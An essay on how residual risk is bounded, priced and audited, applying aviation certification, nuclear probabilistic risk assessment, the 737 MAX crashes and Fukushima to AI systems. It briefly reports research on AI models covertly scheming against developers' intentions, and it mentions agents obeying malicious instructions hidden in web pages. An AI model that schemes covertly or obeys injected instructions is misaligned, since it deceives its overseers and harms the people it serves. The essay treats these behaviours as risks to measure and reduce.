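# Residual risk in AI systems: how it is bounded, priced and audited, compared with aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

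## What residual risk is, and what it means to bound, price and audit it

Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains in a system after the people responsible for it have applied the available safety measures. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have worked with the idea for decades, and it now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, will sometimes produce false statements. An AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, may follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. A driverless car will sometimes crash. Developers can make these events rarer but cannot rule them out.

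A society that wants to use such systems anyway can bound, price and audit the risk that remains. Bounding the risk means setting a defensible upper limit on how often a failure happens or how much damage it does. Pricing it means using liability, insurance premiums or required capital to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Auditing it means having someone other than the developer check whether the safety claims are true and still hold.

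The standard definition of residual risk is "risk remaining after risk treatment". *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes it from an international vocabulary of risk management. Risk here combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, so residual risk exists before anything has gone wrong. One variant in NIST's glossary entry on *residual risk* requires that the responses to a risk have been both "documented and performed", so under that variant a safeguard that exists only in a policy document has not reduced the risk.

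*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, gives two common reasons why some risk remains. A filter trained on past attacks may miss a new kind of attack, and capabilities that are harmless alone, such as reading private files and sending email, can be dangerous together. Some risk remains even after a large improvement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a new training method cut the risk of scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Whoever deploys the model has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

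### Failure, harm and loss

A failure is an event in which the system errs. A harm is an event in which someone gets hurt or ends up worse off, and a loss is what the harm costs. A driverless car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction has failed without harming anyone. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed and so far untested method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, connects the three with an identity from probability theory:

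expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm

Every factor refers to the unit of exposure over which failures are counted, such as a request, a mile or a flight hour. Each factor needs its own evidence. Ordinary testing gives the failure rate. To learn how often a failure becomes a harm, testers have to force failures and watch whether the safeguards catch them. Severity comes from records of what past harms cost.

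In this invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. In 1 request out of 200, the agent approves a refund that the shop's rules forbid. A separate check stops nine in ten of these refunds before they are paid. Each one that is paid costs the shop £80 on average, so the expected loss is 0.005 × 0.1 × £80, or £0.04 per request. Over a million requests a year, the agent makes about 5,000 errors, 500 of which lead to payments, and the shop loses £40,000. Without the check, the agent would make the same number of errors, but the shop would lose £400,000.

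One limit of the identity is that it gives an average, which doesn't show rare, very large losses, known to actuaries as the tail. Suppose a flaw in the shop's software means that one request in ten million costs it £400,000. That flaw also has an expected loss of £0.04 per request, but in roughly nine years out of ten it costs nothing, and in the remaining year it costs ten times the shop's normal annual loss on refunds. A business that can absorb regular refunds might not survive a single loss that large. Srivastava therefore asks for a stress scenario alongside the average. The scenario describes a severe but plausible event and lists its assumptions, without assigning a probability, so that an organisation can assess whether it would survive.

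Tail losses often come from safeguards that fail together. If one check misses 10% of bad refunds, another misses 20%, and they fail independently, 2% will get past both. Without independence, that figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%, as Srivastava notes, and it will be near 10% if the same trick fools both checks. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It matters more for software than for most machines, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses.

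Harm can also occur without any failure. A refund agent that applies a harsh returns policy exactly as written leaves a customer who needed the money worse off, and testing for errors will not find this kind of harm. Misuse also needs separate treatment, because its probability depends on people who react to the system. Assessing it requires estimates of the chance that someone tries, the chance that the attempt succeeds against the controls in place, and the severity if it does. Once people learn that a certain phrase unlocks refunds, attempts multiply, so last month's rate does not predict next month's.

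### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failures. The failure rate is not necessarily zero, but it is unlikely to be large, and a short calculation shows how large it could be. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n succeed is (1 − p)^n. Now find the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

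(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is approximately 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than one in twenty test runs of length n would have no failures. For 99% confidence, the numerator rises to about 4.6.

Doctors know the result as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications, and gave it for samples of more than 30 patients. Under the exact formula, which Srivastava uses, a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials: 29 clean trials put the rate below 1 in 10, 299 below 1 in 100, and 2,995 below 1 in 1,000.

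The derivation rests on assumptions that AI systems strain badly.

- **The trials are independent.** If 3,000 test prompts are really 30 questions in a hundred paraphrases each, and the paraphrases tend to succeed or fail together, then n is closer to 30 than to 3,000. The bound is then about 10%, where the testers believed they had 0.1%.
- **Conditions stay the same.** The bound applies to the mix of inputs in the test. NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. An attacker makes this worse, because attackers search for the inputs that fail.
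- **The system stays the same.** A new model, prompt or tool produces a different system with no test record of its own. Srivastava proposes to tie each piece of evidence to an exact configuration and to discard it after a major change to any component on which it critically depends. Applied strictly, this means that a developer who replaces the model every month can never accumulate more than a month of evidence.

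A simpler condition, also familiar from medicine, is that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked when a drug trial reports no side effects. A chatbot's false answer is easy to miss, particularly if the person who asked did not know the right one.

Even a sound bound is easy to misuse, because it is an upper limit on the risk rather than an estimate of it. Drug regulators apply the rule of three to side effects that surface only after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more generally that using 95% bounds in later decisions, out of caution, may backfire. Suppose a hospital must choose between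 an old device with a known failure rate of 1% and a new one that has had no failures in 100 trials. If it treats the new device's 3% upper limit as its failure rate, it will keep the old one, though the new one may well be safer. The paper recommends using all the available information and carrying the full range of uncertainty into the decision.

### How far to reduce a risk

The shop can use a bound to recalculate its expected loss. Suppose it tests a stricter check on 300 wrongful approvals and the check stops them all. The shop can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 wrongful approvals will get past the check. If the other two figures in the calculation are taken as known, the expected loss falls from £40,000 a year to at most £4,000. At £60,000 a year, the stricter check would cost more than the loss it is expected to prevent.

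The measure fails an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, since it would cost £60,000 and save about £36,000. British safety law is more demanding and requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner of a risk must adopt a safety measure unless they can show that its cost, in money, time or trouble, is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it removes. In HSE's two easy examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

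Most cases fall somewhere between, and HSE has no formula for them, but it does record some rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. A safety measure may be required even if it costs more than its benefits, up to about three times as much for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. At a factor of two, the shop would have to buy its £60,000 check, although the real duty covers health and safety, not a retailer's takings. HSE says plainly that people will sometimes be harmed by a risk that is ALARP, because the only way to eliminate the risk entirely is to stop the activity.

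ALARP works only after someone has put a finite figure, or at least a finite judgment, on the harm. Feakins and colleagues suggest that it could help with the most extreme AI risks. If a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity would look infinite and a conventional risk assessment would break down. They say ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate. It is hard to see how, since no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. The rule would therefore require every conceivable safeguard, including not building the model.

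A company sets out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and stress that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired.

### Why bounding, pricing and auditing need each other

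A bound turns "the system is safe" into a claim that evidence could refute, but it does not settle whether one failure in a thousand is acceptable. NIST deliberately does not prescribe a risk tolerance and leaves that choice to organisations, regulators and the law. A bound also gives a developer no reason to pay for another thousand trials.

Pricing supplies that reason. A developer who must compensate victims, or whose insurer charges more for a worse record, gains from every reduction in the failure rate. To set a premium, the insurer needs an estimate of that rate and some idea of its uncertainty. But a firm may take less care once its insurer bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. A firm that could cause far more damage than it could pay for is "judgment-proof", and liability gives it little reason to worry about the excess. Compensation also does not undo the injury, and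 one of Srivastava's rules forbids recording a transfer of risk as a reduction in harm.

Both the bound and the price depend on information that the developer controls. A company that tests its own product picks the trials, decides what counts as a failure, and can choose the passing mark after seeing the results. An auditor can check all of this if there is something definite to check. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a successful audit as one that quantifies the uncertainty attached to a stated criterion and leads to a model that passes, which is hardly possible without a bound. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models, acknowledges that many of its recommendations depend on, or at least benefit from, clear liability and rules on transparency. Without the transparency rules, companies may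 make no claims worth verifying. The proposal recommends pursuing these reforms in parallel, which seems right because each depends on the others.

### Is some misalignment acceptable?

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that residual risk is unavoidable in principle for autonomous robots that keep learning after they enter service. They leave systems based on language models to future work. They see two ways to attempt alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match human values.

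Developers could try to build a machine that is itself a moral agent. Nobody knows how to do this, it may require something like consciousness, and the machine might arrive at values different from ours. Or they could give the machine a set of values to follow. Someone must then have the authority to choose those values, and not everyone can take part. A short list leaves much to interpretation, and a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their background assumptions and exceptions. Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in both theory and practice, so incidents will keep occurring. Designers should therefore think like a playground builder, who knows that children will fall and so keeps the heights low and the ground soft.

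They would accept the risk that remains on three conditions. First, there must be credible limits on the harm, which account for its severity and reversibility, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, and how small harms add up. Second, the risk must be justified in public, with attention to who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain redress. Third, the assessment must stay open to revision. Their example is playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it hot enough to burn children.

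The impossibility argument does not prove impossibility, because several of its premises are only possibilities, such as that the chosen authority might not represent everyone or that engineers might fail to encode a value. The argument is most convincing where people disagree, since no robot can satisfy everyone about contested values. But people agree about many of the failures that matter most. Nobody thinks a robot should crush a child's hand, and disagreement about other values gives no reason to think that engineers cannot make this extremely rare.

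The argument also doesn't establish how large the residual risk is. A robot that injures someone every week and a robot that does so once in a thousand years both fall short of full alignment. Knowing that some incidents will occur doesn't justify any particular number of them. Aircraft will crash for as long as people fly, but that doesn't excuse an airline that loses one flight in a hundred. Van Lier and colleagues agree that "misalignment is not acceptable simply because it is inevitable". Whether it is acceptable therefore depends entirely on their three conditions, which would be just as reasonable for a designer who thought perfect alignment was unlikely rather than impossible.

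The demand for justification takes account of who bears the risk. The loss identity does not, because an expected loss is the same number whether it falls on the company that profits or on a bystander who never agreed to it. The demand for limits is vaguer. The risk must be reduced "as far as reasonably possible", and a group of experts decides when that has been done, without even the rough multiples that HSE offers. Reassessment is valuable when early incidents are small and someone notices them, which is why the paper proposes introducing robots in stages, with the option to stop. It offers much less protection against a harm that happens once and cannot be reversed. For that kind of harm, the risk has to be within the limit before the system enters service, and the evidence for this may not include a single example of the event.

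## Aircraft certification: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Before an aircraft carries passengers, its manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is very unlikely. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the main US rule, section 25.1309 of the regulations for large aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a largely matching rule under the same number. Both rules require more severe failures to be less likely.

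A manufacturer first lists the aircraft's "failure conditions", such as the loss of all hydraulic power or a false airspeed on both pilots' displays, and sorts them by their effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance on the rule, uses five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
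| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) or less |

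With narrow exceptions, a single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. Manufacturers therefore reach 10⁻⁹ by combining parts that are each much less reliable. Suppose a pump and its backup fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours. If both work at the start of a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both during it is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit.

Now suppose the backup can fail without anyone noticing, and mechanics test it only every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is already broken at a random moment is about 10⁻⁵ × 500, or 0.5%. The rate of losing both pumps rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the limit. Manufacturers must therefore eliminate significant hidden failures where practical, and the safety calculation includes the intervals between inspections.

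### Where the figure came from

The number dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA recounts, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

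10⁻⁶ accidents per hour × 10% = 10⁻⁷ from aircraft systems

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ for each condition

The regulators used the figure of one hundred for convenience, because they had found it impractical to add up every hazard on the aircraft and compare the total with 10⁻⁷.

The computer scientist John Rushby derives the figure another way in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic conditions and none should occur in that time, each can have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. That rate does not ensure that none will occur, because each condition has a 1% chance of occurring during the life of the fleet, and the hundred together would cause one catastrophe on average.

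Fleets are now much larger. Littlewood and Strigini calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A hundred such failure conditions, each at its limit, would cause about ten catastrophes in that fleet over the same period.

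The FAA has kept the value because aircraft safety in service remains acceptable. It credits fail-safe design and engineering judgement along with the numbers, and says the figures are not accident-rate targets. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Why nobody can show 10⁻⁹ for software by testing

Engineers can measure how fast pumps wear out by running many of them. Software does not wear out; its faults are present from the first day and cause failures when certain inputs arrive. Because those inputs arrive more or less at random, software in use has a failure rate per hour, but nobody can measure a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

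By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would need about 340 years, and a change to the program could invalidate the result.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure through Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

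t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is one half. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. Reaching the same confidence with less testing requires strong prior grounds for trusting the software, and the confidence then comes almost entirely from those grounds.

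*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults before the program's failure probability fell to 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Finding the last of these faults would take hundreds of thousands of years. Testers also cannot assume that every repair works, since a repair may introduce a new fault.

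Alternatively, separate teams could each write a version of the program, and the aircraft could act on the majority result. If the versions failed independently, their modest failure rates would multiply into a tiny one, as with the pumps. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Some inputs are harder than others, so different teams' programs are likely to fail on the same ones. Ordinary testing can't establish independence either, because if two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failure.

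Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that simulation now makes very long tests feasible. But a billion simulated hours prove little if the equipment that runs the test or the program that checks the results is faulty.

### What certification demands of software instead

Certification sets no failure rate for software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing can be impossible for complex systems, so it allows "development assurance", which means controlling how engineers specify, write and check a system to minimise errors. DO-178C, the usual standard for software, offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, this is because the available methods did not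 give "results in which confidence can be placed".

Each program receives a level from A to E, according to the worst failure condition it could cause. Level A is for software that could cause a catastrophe. Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Developers must link requirements, code and tests to one another, control every change, and have people outside the development team check some of the work.

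One level A objective covers decisions in the code that depend on several conditions. For example, if a function acts only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. They derive the tests from the written requirements but measure coverage on the code. Rushby explains that this also forces engineers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that can never run.

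Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, although their permitted failure rates differ by a factor of 100. The objectives all concern correctness, and Rushby calls it a conundrum why more evidence of correctness should justify a lower failure rate. One answer is that the evidence raises the probability that the software contains no catastrophic faults. Software without such faults never causes a catastrophe, however long the fleet flies, so a program with a 90% chance of being free of them has at most a 10% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. That matches the chance of a catastrophe among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

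Nobody has measured that 90%, though. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n past projects. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give about 92%, which might be tolerable for one program but not for every critical program on an aircraft. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that someone has verified the earlier successes. In their 2011 article, they complain that engineers still have little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help.

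The safety record was nevertheless very good. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. He partly credits the standard, but also credits thorough accident investigations, slow changes in design, and the small number of companies, all with long experience.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

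Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. Certification rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and allow a single fault to cause it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

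The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and start to correct it within about four seconds, although Boeing left MCAS out of the manual it gave them. Its engineers tested the assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that they had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. A false high reading also triggers the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and can set off airspeed and altitude alerts, so a real crew would face several apparent emergencies at once. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

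On 29 October 2018 a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had met the same fault on that aircraft the day before and had landed safely after cutting power to the stabiliser motor. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX.

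The bound failed because Boeing put unwanted activation in too low a severity class. In terms of the loss identity, it treated the probability of harm, given a failure, as close to zero. Had it classified unwanted activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited a design with one sensor, however reliable. Even if all of the fewer than 400 aircraft in service had flown day and night from May 2017, two crashes would be a rate of about 3 per 10 million hours, or 300 times the catastrophic limit.

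The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, so DO-178C did not protect against the crashes, and on a narrow definition they did not involve a software error. The requirements were wrong because they let one sensor trigger repeated nose-down movements.

The audit failed in a different way. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work. Rushby, writing before the MAX, admitted that this could look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but noted the argument that insiders know their systems better and that the arrangement provides more reviewers. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, some FAA flight-test staff learned of the change. But the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change and that key FAA engineers were unaware of it. Those engineers were the people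 best placed to question the classification, and they were working from an outdated description of the system.

Either an honest classification or a well-informed review could have prevented the crashes. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had already ordered airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. This was a poor decision about a known risk, and better measurement would not have corrected it.

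Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree. The system now activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020 and required simulator training for pilots. The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over company employees who work on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

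The FAA's 2024 guidance follows that law's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. A manufacturer that relies on the crew should now verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. If they might not, the manufacturer should consider the consequences and determine which tasks or systems to change. But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew responds correctly, so the quality of the specialists' judgement is the only safeguard against repeating the assumption behind MCAS.

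### Certifying machine learning

Machine learning weakens the process that regulators use in place of a failure rate. Under DO-178C, engineers trace code back to written requirements. A neural network that finds runways in camera images relies on a very large set of numbers fitted to examples, and no individual number can be traced to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, nevertheless see a use for such systems in tasks where conventional engineering struggles, such as recognising surroundings in poor visibility.

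In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to write a development standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but in late 2026 the committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. Supporting reports are due in mid-2027, including one on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

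EASA's rules are unfinished too. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) or works cooperatively with them (Level 2). A second proposal will apply its general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

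EASA showcased one such assistant in September 2026. Kairós Aeroespacial designed it to organise information and compare options for the crew while leaving the decision to the pilot. Level 3, or advanced automation, includes operations in which the human is remote or absent. EASA added Level 3 to a concept paper in June 2026, but the first proposed rules do not cover it. No general European rule yet permits machine learning in any cockpit function, so manufacturers that want to use it must agree terms with the regulator case by case.

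The developer must define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the network may operate, such as a range of altitudes, weather and light. It must show that its data represent that domain, check the training process and the finished model, and verify the model again on the aircraft's hardware. In a 2024 report on the evidence needed to certify such components, NASA concentrates on networks that stop learning before installation and so remain the same in flight as when they were tested.

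EASA's framework also includes "safety risk mitigation", for the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain or verify the network. A conventional program might, for example, disconnect the network when conditions fall outside its domain. In the 2024 edition of its concept paper, EASA also anticipated restricting applications that use machine learning in items at assurance levels A or B until it had more experience.

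These safeguards have to close the gap between the error rate a network can achieve and the rate the rule allows. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours, and any uncaught error would be catastrophic. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the safeguard may miss no more than one error in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 staged errors without a miss. An automatic monitor could be tested on that many in simulation, though the result is valid only if the staged errors resemble real ones. No pilot could be tested that many times, so a design that relies on the pilot to catch the network's errors has to assume the pilot's response, as Boeing did for MCAS.

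## Nuclear power: calculated accident rates, shared liability and peer inspection

Nuclear engineers use a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to try to add up all the hazards at a power station, which Concorde's regulators did not attempt for the aircraft. The engineers are most concerned about core damage. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if the cooling stops, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material.

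### How engineers calculate an accident rate

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) begins with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or the loss of electricity from the grid. An event tree traces what could happen next, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. To find the probability of each branch, analysts draw a fault tree, which traces a safeguard's failure back to the faults that could cause it.

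Take an invented reactor that loses grid power once in ten years. It has two diesel generators, and either can run the cooling pumps. When called on, a generator fails to start 6 times in 10,000, gets no fuel 3 times in 10,000, and fails to connect to the pumps once in 10,000. Any of these faults is enough to disable it, so the analyst joins them with an "OR" gate and adds them, which gives 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The plant loses emergency power only if both generators fail. That calls for an "AND" gate, which multiplies:

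10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

If both generators fail, batteries power some cooling for a few hours while the staff try to restore power. Suppose the staff fail to restore it in time once in ten attempts, and the containment, the thick-walled building around the reactor, fails in one core-damage accident out of ten. The event tree then has four outcomes.

| After the grid fails | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
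|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.1 × nearly 1 | About 0.1 |
| Both fail, but staff restore power in time | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Both fail, the core is damaged, the containment holds | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Both fail, the core is damaged, the containment fails | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.1 | 10⁻⁹ |

The two outcomes with core damage add up to 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), or once in 100 million reactor-years. Analysts repeat this calculation for every initiating event they can think of, and the total is the plant's core damage frequency. They also add up the frequencies of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can leave, which gives the large early release frequency.

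### How a shared cause defeats backups

The figure of one in a million for losing both generators assumes that they fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. The chance of losing both is then the sum of two parts:

shared causes: 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

separate causes: (0.9 × 10⁻³)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

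The total probability that both generators fail is about 1 in 10,000 demands, a hundred times higher than before, and the core damage frequency rises by the same factor. A third identical generator would barely help, because a cause that disables all three would keep the figure near 1 in 10,000, even though three independent generators would fail together only once in a billion demands. The owner would do better to buy a generator of another design and put it somewhere else. If that cut the portion of failures with a shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth, two generators would fail together about once in 100,000 demands.

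At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, flooding was the shared cause of the failures. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the site, which was prepared for one of about 6 metres. It flooded generators, electrical switchgear and batteries, and only one generator, an air-cooled model, kept supplying power. That generator saved two reactors that had already been shut down for inspection, but the cores of the three that had been running melted.

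Data on diesel engines could not have predicted this, because the accident rate depended on how often a wave that high arrives. A PRA can include such waves. US regulators had analysed accidents caused by earthquakes and floods in a 1990 study of five plants (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). But analysts have to think of the shared cause and then estimate its frequency, often from very few events.

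### From the first estimates to safety goals

Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster failed. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric proposed to derive it from the chain of small malfunctions leading to the disaster, but the company gave up within months. In the mid-1960s a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US regulator, put the chance of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission did not believe the estimate and later attributed much of the error to common-cause failures.

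In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission launched a much larger study, WASH-1400, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its team of more than 50 people analysed two reactors in detail. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result in 1975. WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, gives the study's estimate as one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. That was more frequent than experts had expected, though Rasmussen's team concluded that most such accidents would do less harm than people feared. They found that small leaks of coolant mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that designers had focused on.

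The executive summary compared reactor accidents with plane crashes and earthquakes and made the estimates look far more certain than they were. In 1978, a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method but concluded that the team had understated its uncertainty and had not dealt properly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

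Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, the kind of small leak that Rasmussen's team had warned about. But the operators, misled by their instruments, also turned off pumps they needed, and Bartel points out that the study did not include this sequence. The accident illustrates that a PRA is better at ranking dangers than at estimating the total risk.

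After the accident, the NRC set out to decide how safe a reactor had to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) follows the argument to the policy of 1986, which has two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
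- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

An industry method that the NRC has endorsed for new kinds of reactor turns these into 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year. To check a plant against them directly, an analyst must model the weather, the evacuation and the doses people receive. In the 1990s the NRC's staff therefore adopted two simpler guidelines: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴) and a large early release less than once in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). The release figure is enough to meet the objective for prompt deaths if such a release would kill an average person within a mile no more than 5% of the time:

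10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

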